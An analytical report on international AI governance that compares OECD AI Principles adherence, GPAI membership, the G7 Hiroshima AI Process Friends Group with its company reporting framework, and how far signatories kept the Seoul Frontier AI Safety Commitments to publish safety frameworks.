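All six non-members that joined the AI Principles in 2019 were trying to become OECD members. Colombia had begun accession talks in 2013 and Costa Rica in 2015, and Colombia had already signed its accession agreement. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania had applied and were waiting for the Council to open talks, which it did in January 2022. Bulgaria and Croatia had also applied for membership but did not adhere to the principles at the launch, and neither did any of the roughly 150 other non-members.

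Countries applying to join the OECD had a good reason to adhere. The framework the Council adopted in 2017 for considering prospective members covers a country's economy and public institutions, and how far it has taken part in OECD committees and adhered to OECD legal instruments. A government waiting for the Council's decision could improve its record by adhering to a new instrument, particularly one that needed no legislation.

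If the Council opens talks, the candidate submits an initial memorandum assessing its laws, policies and practices against every OECD legal instrument in force. The OECD (2025) counted 270 of these in its annual update on standards. OECD committees then review the candidate's position in their fields and can press for changes before the existing members decide, unanimously, whether to admit it. The AI Principles are among these instruments, so a candidate will eventually have to take a position on them.

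Candidates do not seem to face much pressure to adhere early, though. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* lists eight candidates: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand. Only four were Adherents in December 2023. Bulgaria and Croatia were not, although they had been in accession talks for nearly two years. They could settle the AI Principles along with everything else in those talks.

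A government that would never sign an AI treaty may still adhere to the principles because it wants to join the OECD. Appearing on the 2019 list is therefore decent evidence that a country wanted OECD membership, but poor evidence that it wanted binding rules on AI.

Candidates that complete the process do take on legal obligations, because they accept the OECD's founding convention and become subject to the organisation's binding Decisions. These cover subjects such as chemicals and waste shipments, not AI. The OECD has not been moving towards a binding text on AI either. In June 2025 it was drafting a new standard on AI in the labour market, which it also planned to issue as a non-binding Recommendation.

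Egypt, Singapore and Saudi Arabia were not candidates, so they must have had other reasons for joining. Egypt had already adhered to the OECD's investment Declaration, as had Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Romania and Ukraine. Six of the nine non-member countries that support the AI Principles thus come from a small group that already worked closely with the OECD, and for them adhering to one more text was close to routine.

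Singapore had an interest in GPAI, which it helped to found in 2020. Saudi coverage of the 2025 adherence focused on the country's international standing. The Saudi Gazette article mentioned a regional AI observatory that Saudi Arabia had launched with the OECD, a research centre on AI ethics in Riyadh, and the country's third-place world ranking in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, behind the United States and the United Kingdom. It also listed Saudi Arabia's existing data protection law and guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes. The article reported no new law or policy that would follow from adherence.

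### GPAI membership as a reward

The most concrete benefit of adhering is that a non-member can apply to join GPAI. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets three conditions that a new member must meet and continue to meet. It must have adhered to the Recommendation, show that it plays an active part, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the work.

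A country starts by emailing the secretariat to express interest. After a preliminary examination, the secretariat may invite it to fill in an application form and supply information on the three conditions. The applicant may attend GPAI meetings while its application is pending. Existing members receive the form as the applicant submitted it and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an application. If they agree, the new member and the OECD exchange letters.

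The new member then pays dues of EUR 20,000 a year. The plan for the merger with the OECD, approved by GPAI (2024), exempted countries that already contribute to the OECD's core budget. GPAI's members had previously contributed EUR 54,000 each to its secretariat, so the merger cut the contribution by almost two-thirds. Any government that wanted to join could afford either sum, so paying the dues does little to distinguish committed governments from uncommitted ones. Any screening of applicants comes from the consensus rule.

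In return, a country gets a say in GPAI that adherence alone does not provide. All members meet at least twice a year in GPAI's Plenary, where they approve its reports, programme of work and budget. They also decide on new members, so even a new member can veto an applicant. Ministers meet separately in a Council, which met in New Delhi in February 2026. Members can nominate specialists to a community of more than 500 experts and designate national AI institutes to work with it. The merger plan also promised that members' citizens would become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. Members outside the OECD have the same rights in these matters as France or the United States.

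Only two countries have joined under these rules. According to the OECD, GPAI had 44 member countries after the merger, and Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the number to 46 in February 2026. Saudi Arabia joined eight months after it adhered to the Principles. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presented its membership as another step in the kingdom's efforts to shape global AI governance. The short interval suggests that Saudi Arabia may have adhered partly so that it could apply to GPAI.

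Malta does not fit that explanation. It had adhered by December 2023, before GPAI's members had agreed on the merger or its entry conditions, and it entered more than two years later. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered but are still not GPAI members. They may not have applied, or an existing member may have objected. More than half of the eight non-member countries that had adhered by the end of 2023 were still outside GPAI in 2026 or had only just entered.

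The admission of Saudi Arabia also shows that the human rights condition was not applied as a demanding test of a country's general record. Human rights organisations have criticised the Saudi government for years, including for executions and the imprisonment of critics, yet every existing member agreed to let the country in. They may have judged that its recent work on AI ethics was enough, or that they would have more influence over a major investor in AI if it joined.

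India, Senegal and Serbia are GPAI members although none of them is on the OECD's list of Adherents. They joined under GPAI's earlier terms of reference, which let members accept an annex of principles copied word for word from the Recommendation without adhering to the Recommendation itself. At the merger, GPAI treated the two forms of acceptance as equivalent and took in all existing members on an equal footing. Under the merger plan, India would co-chair the Plenary for the rest of 2024 and Serbia would do so in 2025. A government could therefore hold one of the most influential positions in the partnership without becoming an Adherent, though new applicants can no longer join this way.

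GPAI membership does not lead to a legal obligation to regulate AI. GPAI's Plenary approves analysis, guidance and frameworks, and runs projects. Members must pay dues and keep meeting the entry conditions, but GPAI cannot require them to pass an AI law. Members could agree on tougher conditions, but they decide by consensus, so any member, including the newest, could block the change.

GPAI might still affect its members through what their officials learn at its meetings. A country that adheres to the principles but doesn't join GPAI gets less of this contact. If adherence works as a first step, its effects should be easier to find in Saudi Arabia or Singapore than in Egypt or Peru.

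### What the OECD's monitoring can show

The OECD's favourable 2024 report relied mainly on the number of policies Adherents had adopted. In January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from the 46 adhering countries and the EU. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By the time of the report, 41 Adherents had one, three more were writing one, and only two had neither.

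Adherents and the EU had reported an average of about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions had averaged about seven. This difference cannot be attributed to adherence, because most Adherents are wealthy OECD countries with large civil services and research budgets, and would probably have had more AI policies anyway. They also have closer ties to the OECD and may report more of what they do.

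The figures come largely from the governments themselves. Twice a year the OECD invites a national contact point in each jurisdiction to fill in a structured survey on new policies, their budgets and their target groups. For the 2024 report it also sent government delegates in its working party on AI a questionnaire about implementation difficulties and whether the principles were still relevant. Countries that have not adhered can also report to the database, so reporting is not something a government takes on by joining.

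Such counts are weak evidence of the effect of joining. One entry in the database, OECD's *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a training programme that Saudi Arabia launched in September 2024. The Saudi contact point added the entry in August 2025, two months after the country adhered. It therefore raises the number of Saudi entries after adherence, even though the programme began nine months before Saudi Arabia joined.

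The report treats the number of initiatives as demonstrating Adherents' commitment to the principles. This is a weak inference even where the dates are right, because a database entry may be a statute with penalties, a research grant or a committee. The report's examples from non-members include Egypt's National Council for AI and a committee that oversees Brazil's AI strategy, which may be useful but are not binding rules.

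The OECD also compared national strategies with the principles and found a lot in common. Most strategies include research funding and plans to teach people new skills, as the Recommendation advises, but almost any government worried about its economy would do these things. Stronger evidence comes from Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, which told the OECD that their national strategies drew on its text. Their cases show that the principles can influence policy, but because all four are OECD members, they don't show that a non-member changes its policy after adhering.

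OECD staff have used more thorough methods in other fields. For a report on the Recommendation on Public Procurement, they surveyed Adherents in 2024 about specific practices, calculated what percentage had adopted each one, and asked individual governments to clarify doubtful answers. In a similar survey on AI, they could ask whether public bodies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or whether a person harmed by an automated decision can challenge it. They could then repeat the questions over several years and compare Adherents with countries that have not joined.

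The OECD's reports on other Recommendations are sometimes blunter. It found that some Adherents had important gaps in implementing its text on environmental assessment, for example in public participation. When it reviewed policy coherence for sustainable development, it also found significant gaps. Since these reports can be critical, the favourable verdict on AI is more than a formality. But it may partly reflect how little the AI text requires, since a government can follow much of it by writing a strategy and funding research.

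The newer OECD.AI Index is a step towards proper measurement. The OECD designed it to measure countries' AI capabilities and track their progress in implementing the Recommendation, and published its technical paper in February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 indicators and follows the five policy recommendations to governments. Because it scores countries individually, it could embarrass a government that had done little.

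The index has changed little for non-members so far. The OECD (2026) describes it in the paper's foreword as a comparison across OECD member countries, so Adherents such as Egypt and Peru appear to be left out. The OECD also thanks contributors from Brazil and Saudi Arabia, who helped to develop the index although it apparently does not yet apply to their countries. The index also does not cover the five general principles, which include respect for human rights and accountability. A country could score well on research spending and skills even if its police used AI in ways that go against those principles.

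The OECD's data therefore cannot show whether adherence changed what any of the nine countries did. Even a careful comparison with similar countries that have not adhered would leave considerable doubt, because the group is small and six of the nine were already in close contact with the OECD.

### How the OECD definition entered binding law

One part of the Recommendation, its definition of an "AI system", has clearly passed into binding law. According to the 2024 report, both the EU's 2024 AI Act and the AI Convention adopted the OECD's updated version. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as forecasts, text or decisions, that can affect physical or digital environments. These systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

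The AI Convention follows this wording almost exactly. The AI Act contains the same elements but brings autonomy and adaptiveness into the main part of the definition. Lawmakers had a practical reason to borrow the wording, since a company that sells the same software in several countries would not want it to count as AI in some but not in others.

The OECD also took account of others' work when it revised its definition. One change replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to align the definition with other international processes. To some extent, the OECD was also writing a definition that it knew lawmakers might use. Its committee approved the new text in October 2023 and the Council adopted it in November, while negotiators in Brussels and Strasbourg were still working on their own texts.

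The definition of an AI system in the OECD Recommendation sets the scope of its advice, while much the same wording in the AI Act helps determine whether a company has legal duties. For example, under the OECD's principles, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants should provide meaningful information "appropriate to the context". The AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk and sets requirements for them on matters such as risk management and human oversight, with fines for companies that break the rules. A spam filter can meet the same definition, but its developer has almost no duties under the Act.

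The duties thus come from the categories and requirements that EU lawmakers wrote, not from the definition. Some of the Act's requirements resemble the OECD's principles on transparency and safety. But a statement that AI systems should be safe is general, so lawmakers had to decide for themselves which systems to cover, how safe they must be, who checks them and what happens to a company that fails.

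Adherence did not make the definition law in any country. Malta and Romania are Adherents outside the OECD, and the AI Act applies there because both belong to the EU. It also applies in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, three other EU members outside the OECD, which had not adhered when the OECD drew up its list of Adherents in December 2023.

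## How the Hiroshima AI Process grew from the G7 to a Friends Group

A government that joins the Friends Group supports texts that mainly set out what companies should do. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they issued the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Each has 11 points, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a resource page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Under the Code, developers should identify risks, look for vulnerabilities after releasing a system, report publicly on it, keep it secure and help people trace AI-generated content to its source. They should also invest in safety research, work on technical standards and apply AI to global problems.

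In December 2023 the G7 added a version of the principles for "all AI actors", which also covers organisations that deploy or use AI. A government agency with a chatbot could count, but the principles concern how organisations build and use AI systems, not which laws a country passes. Unlike the OECD's principles, the Hiroshima texts contain no recommendations to governments, so a government that supports their "spirit" can do little to carry them out except encourage its companies to follow them.

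### Who joined, and how

Prime Minister Kishida announced the Friends Group at the OECD in Paris on 2 May 2024. Newsday (2024) reported that he said 49 countries and regions had signed up but did not name any. The latest full list, in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, included 57 countries and the European Union in October 2025. Twenty of the countries were outside both the G7 and the OECD: Argentina, Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Malta, Nigeria, Romania, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

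| Date | Countries and regions in the group | Countries outside the G7 and the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | 12 |
| February 2025 | 55 | 17 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 20 |
| March 2026 | 66 | About 27 |

The earlier figures in the last column were calculated by working backwards. According to the ministry's *News & Updates*, Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined between May and December 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. The figure for March 2026 is an estimate. Switzerland, the only OECD member missing from the October list, had joined by March, as had Peru. If nobody left, the other seven of the eight newcomers must come from outside the OECD.

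The Friends Group attracted about 27 OECD non-members in less than two years, while the OECD AI Principles attracted nine in seven years. This is roughly what we would expect if governments join to send a signal that demands little of them, since the Friends Group demands even less than the Principles do. Still, 27 is only about 17% of the United Nations members outside the OECD, and relations with Japan probably influence which of them join. Of the eight non-OECD countries that joined between the launch and October 2025, five are in Southeast Asia, where Japan has long been a major donor and investor.

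Japan's descriptions of the group mention no entry test, fee or duty to report. The first members may have joined by invitation, since Arab News wrote that the United Arab Emirates had been "selected". The date of joining can also be unclear. Japan announced Cambodia's membership in September 2024, but Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) dates it to May of that year. This four-month discrepancy makes no difference in the group, but under a treaty it could decide whether a state had broken its obligations.

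### Two meetings in Tokyo

Friends Group governments first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials, mostly at director-general level, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), a report by NICT, a Japanese research institute that took part. The officials presented their governments' AI policies, heard from international organisations and visited Japanese laboratories.

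The communications ministry set out its aims for the meeting in *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a slide deck on international developments around the process. It hoped to work with more countries beyond the G7, train officials from developing countries, and get AI developers in each member country to report on how they follow the Code. The last aim is the most useful for judging the group because outsiders can count how many developers report.

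At the same meeting, Japan launched the Partners' Community, a parallel group for companies, public agencies and international organisations. Its 16 founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the OECD and the World Bank, according to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025). Partners are supposed to help governments understand the process and to encourage developers to report, but according to the slides, they take on no obligations, financial or otherwise. The community had grown to 38 organisations by March 2026.

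Japan had higher ambitions for the second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae announced it as a ministerial conference, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). Only nine countries took part at ministerial level: Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country among them. Of the 66 members, 34 came, and Brazil attended as an observer, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

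The share of members attending fell from almost three-quarters to about half while the group grew. Tokyo is far from many of them, so their absence is only weak evidence of indifference. Still, the absent members skipped the group's main activity that year, and Japan's account includes no mention of any consequence for them.

### What the Action Plan commits members to

The meeting's main product was the Action Plan for 2026, which has seven items. For four of them, an outsider could check at least whether an event took place or a paper appeared. One more is partly checkable, and the other two are too open-ended to check.

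| Item | Who leads it | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and on reporting under the Code | OECD, Japan, Thailand | Yes. Thailand plans a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit. |
| Seminars and roundtables on AI governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt, Singapore, companies and other organisations | Yes. Some have dates, such as an Adobe seminar in the second half of 2026. |
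| Information about AI governance on websites | Companies and international organisations | No. There is no minimum amount, and many of the sites already existed. |
| Studies of how the process fits with other governance frameworks | Japan, Singapore, a South Korean school | Yes. The school plans a working paper, and Singapore a comparison with Southeast Asian guidance. |
| Examples of useful AI and related policies on websites | Japan, companies and other organisations | No. Any new web page would do. |
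| AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members | World Bank, Japan | Yes, though the plan sets no number of courses or places. |
| Programmes for young AI specialists | International organisations, Japan's aid agency, Microsoft | Partly. One partner promises three panel discussions, while the aid agency will "scale up" its training by an unstated amount. |

Partners have already kept some of these promises. CAIDP, for example, has published the resource page it proposed on the Hiroshima process. But even the items that can be checked measure activity rather than results. Thailand would fulfil the plan by holding its workshop, even if no government changed a policy afterwards.

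Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand are the only governments that lead an item in the plan, which gives the other 62 members no task of their own. Egypt is to help lead seminars, but the annex describing individual projects has no Egyptian entry (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The largest numbers in the annex come from the United Nations Development Programme, which intends to mobilise $10 billion to unlock 40 million jobs and $1 trillion in economic growth by 2035. Nobody could verify those results within the plan's one-year life, and it would be hard to tell how much of them the Friends Group had caused. No item commits a government to pass a law, adopt a policy or report on its own conduct.

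### How companies report under the Code

The OECD monitors companies under the Code through its Reporting Framework, which it developed at the G7's request (G7 Italian Presidency, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

In the original version, an organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections. It describes how it identifies and manages risks, how it protects its systems, what it tells the public, and who is responsible internally. The remaining sections cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and efforts to spread the benefits of AI. The organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months.

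The OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. Organisations that complete the process appear under a "HAIP Brand" (after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process) on an OECD website. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the yearly deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to its own report. Removal would be embarrassing, but the rules mention no other penalty.

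The first round produced 25 reports. Some published analyses give a lower total because they appeared before the last reports came in.

| Country | First-round reports, 2025 | Reports in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
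| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the main independent evaluation. It is based on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people, and interviews with developers, officials and campaigners. The reports were 9 to 60 pages long and came from organisations ranging from Microsoft to firms with fewer than ten employees. Some organisations found that writing a report helped them clarify responsibilities and spot gaps in their own policies.

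Readers outside the companies learned less. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post on the first 20 reports, participants also strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others.

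The OECD launched a revised version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler and more structured, with separate tracks for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or deploy them. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These changes address several complaints about the first version, especially from small firms. The OECD still publishes reports without reviewing their content, so the problem of verification remains.

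Public pledges to report did not reliably predict what companies did next. At the launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By late November, only about 20 of those it named had published a report that year. Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had not. They may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but the cut-off for its next analysis was 1 September. At least nine of the 25 first-round reporters, including Amazon and SoftBank, had also gone more than 12 months without filing again.

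### Did joining lead a country's companies to report?

There is little sign that the Friends Group led companies to report on how they apply the G7's Code. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had committed to report by the framework's launch in February 2025, three weeks before Friends Group governments first met. All 13 were American or Japanese, and all followed through, supplying just over half of the first-round reports. In total, 20 of the 25 first-round reports came from G7 countries, which had written the Code.

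Infosys, a large Indian technology company, and MGOIT, a tiny Romanian firm, are the only organisations from outside the OECD that have reported. India and Romania were founding members of the Friends Group, so their governments might have encouraged the two companies, although MGOIT published its first report before the first Tokyo meeting. By late November 2026, no other organisation from either country had reported, nor had any from the eight non-OECD countries that joined between the launch and October 2025.

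Most of those eight had no chance to report. An organisation can report only if its country belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or has adhered to the OECD AI Principles. Friends Group membership does not count. This rule apparently excludes companies in ten of the 20 non-OECD members on the October 2025 list: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Japan invited governments to Tokyo partly so that their developers would report, yet a Malaysian developer could not report even if its government wanted it to. The OECD kept the rule for the pilot of version 2.0.

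France had been in the process from the start, but no French organisation reported in the first round. Ten did in 2026, after the OECD launched the new version in Paris during France's G7 presidency. France's membership had not changed, so it cannot explain the increase. The simpler form, the publicity and direct recruitment by the hosts are more likely explanations. The United Kingdom and Italy, also G7 members, had still produced no reports by late November.

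Bogen and colleagues found that most developers and deployers in the Partners' Community had reported, but this is probably a selection effect rather than a sign that the community is more effective. Many of these companies had committed to report before the community existed, and Anthropic published its first report in April 2025, months before the ministry announced that the company had joined.

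### Training, shared vocabulary and a voice

The best argument for the Friends Group is that it gives officials from countries with little experience of AI policy regular contact with those who have more. Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, makes this case in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. Takemi argues that summit declarations alone rarely produce lasting cooperation, and that years of questionnaires, consultations and meetings helped participants in the Hiroshima process build a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. The evidence includes three-hour breakout sessions in Tokyo and changes made to the second version of the framework after feedback on the first company reports.

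That feedback improved the framework, but it came mainly from companies and experts, so it is weak evidence of what governments learned. A better test would be whether officials in Cambodia or Kenya later used ideas from the meetings in their own rules. Singapore's project to compare the Code with Southeast Asian guidance could provide such evidence, because it would show where the two overlap and what a country in the region would have to add.

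Training is a more concrete benefit. The World Bank's courses are for Friends Group members, and Cambodia's minister used the 2026 meeting to discuss digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and training with the Japanese minister. However, some of Japan's help is available without joining. *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Japan hosted AI officials from seven countries in the same week as the meeting. The countries included Brazil, which was only an observer in the group, and the Philippines, which had not been on the October list. Japan also has commercial reasons to help. In *AI Diplomacy*, the foreign ministry says it wants to promote the global expansion of Japan's AI business, and the visiting officials toured Japanese AI companies.

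Supporters also value the group for including countries that had no part in drafting the Code. When Australia joined, its government wrote in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* that the group would help bring in diverse voices from the Indo-Pacific. Members get to present their policies and can lead projects, as Thailand and Singapore have. So far this gives them some influence over how others apply the Code but none over its wording, since the Action Plan has no item on revising it.

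### No test, no review and no duties for governments

CAIDP has made the most direct case against relying on the process. In June 2025 its president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They called for enforceable laws based on the Hiroshima principles and for ratification of the AI Convention. But they also welcomed the company reports as a meaningful step, and CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community.

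It is also hard to tell which governments in the group are serious, because the group has nothing like the OECD's implementation reports or the GPAI members' veto over applicants. A government can therefore gain prestige as soon as it joins. When the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, its AI minister, Omar Sultan AlOlama, wrote that the country "shines as a symbol of innovation and collaboration".

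Joining also does not show whose rules a government would prefer if it had to choose. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia all took part at ministerial level in Tokyo in March 2026. Four months later, the same four countries became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). They may simply want training, investment and a say wherever these are offered. That is a sensible policy for smaller countries, and neither Japan nor China has made them choose.

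## How companies were added to the Seoul commitments, and what became law

The companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul accepted a task with a deadline, so outsiders can check their record more easily than that of governments in the Friends Group. AGORA's copy of the text has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable by assigning internal roles and resources, and be suitably open about this work with outsiders, including governments.

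The hardest promises concern safety frameworks, risk thresholds and stopping work on a model whose risks cannot be kept below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Each company also had to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. The promise to stop applies regardless of what competitors do.

The commitments leave companies some discretion. Companies may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. They may also change their approach over time, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. The commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind the leaders could argue that it has no such model, although the promise to publish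 a framework contains no exception for such companies.

### From 16 companies to 20

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government updated a document on its website to add four companies to the list: the American chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported the change and asked the UK technology ministry about it, but got no reply.

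On its page, the UK government says only that the additional organisations "have agreed" to the commitments. The commitments include no joining procedure or criteria and establish no body to examine applicants, so a company apparently joined by telling the government that it agreed. The government cannot have required companies to publish a framework before joining, because MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one.

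No company seems to have joined or left since. The government's page had not been updated again by mid-2026, and companies that missed the deadline stayed on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers, had not signed by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

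The Paris summit was the obvious occasion to check who had kept the promise, but the French hosts had shifted its focus to investment and innovation. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that participating organisations presented the company frameworks offsite, in hastily arranged hotel sessions. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's closing statement.

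A year later in New Delhi, the Indian government announced a new set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes one promise to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and another to test models better in under-represented languages. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 companies that joined, seven of them Seoul signatories. Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the new pledges did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. The summits therefore moved to another subject instead of building on the Seoul list, and checking compliance fell to non-profits.

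### Who published a framework

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of the frameworks companies have published. A listing does not mean that METR endorses the framework. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. The table shows the position in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

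| | Original 16 companies | Four companies added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

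The Future of Life Institute checked seven of these companies again, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had updated their frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no public framework. In a November 2025 indicator, the institute had listed Z.ai's framework as published, but METR found no such document a month later, and the institute's newer edition also lists none.

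Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies on a stricter test, whether each had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarised the same tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments in full, four did so in part and six fell short. These counts are consistent with METR's index, since ten of the original 16 had published a framework and The Midas Project apparently considered four of those incomplete. Even the six that passed did not get high marks, because a company could include every component and still describe its thresholds vaguely.

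Two of the four companies that joined late published a framework (50%), compared with ten of the original 16 (63%). Chance alone would often produce a result like this. With so few late joiners, one more framework would have raised their rate to 75%. If every signatory had a 60% chance of publishing, which is the rate for the whole list, two or fewer of any four companies would publish about 52% of the time.

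A company's nationality predicts whether it published a framework better than its date of joining does. Nine of the 11 American signatories published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. Of the four companies that joined late, the two American ones published a framework and the two Chinese ones did not.

### Did the deadline change what companies did?

Three of the twelve frameworks predate the commitments, so they are not evidence that the commitments worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted them, and the Seoul text drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the summit.

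The other 13 original signatories are a better test. Seven of them had published by March 2025, and the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. METR's first report, in August 2024, compared only the three early frameworks. METR counted twelve by March 2025 and still twelve in December. If companies had published only because the practice was spreading through the industry, a few more frameworks would probably have appeared in those nine months. However, the remaining companies may never have intended to publish.

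The companies that published were also the ones most likely to have safety staff and to face questions from governments and the press. An earlier set of pledges, made to the US government from 2023 onwards, shows the same pattern. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on those pledges, using public evidence for 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 54%, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

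The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, scored an average of 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%, according to the full version of the paper. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also published a framework after Seoul. This looks partly like a selection effect, because the same companies do well whichever pledge is examined. The scores may understate what companies do, since Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had disclosed.

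The commitments probably sped up, and in some cases caused, the publication of several frameworks by large companies already open to the idea. They had no visible effect on the eight signatories that published nothing or something narrower.

### What the frameworks promise

A framework typically names dangerous abilities and links each one to a precaution. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 framework required stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones.

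METR compared all twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others may still have met the commitments, which let a company define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. But ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a framework with the combination that the Seoul text most plainly describes.

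In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare the same twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, as the researchers acknowledge. However, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices already in use.

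Vague wording explains many of the low marks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which is a promise almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving a company's own methods than for holding it to account.

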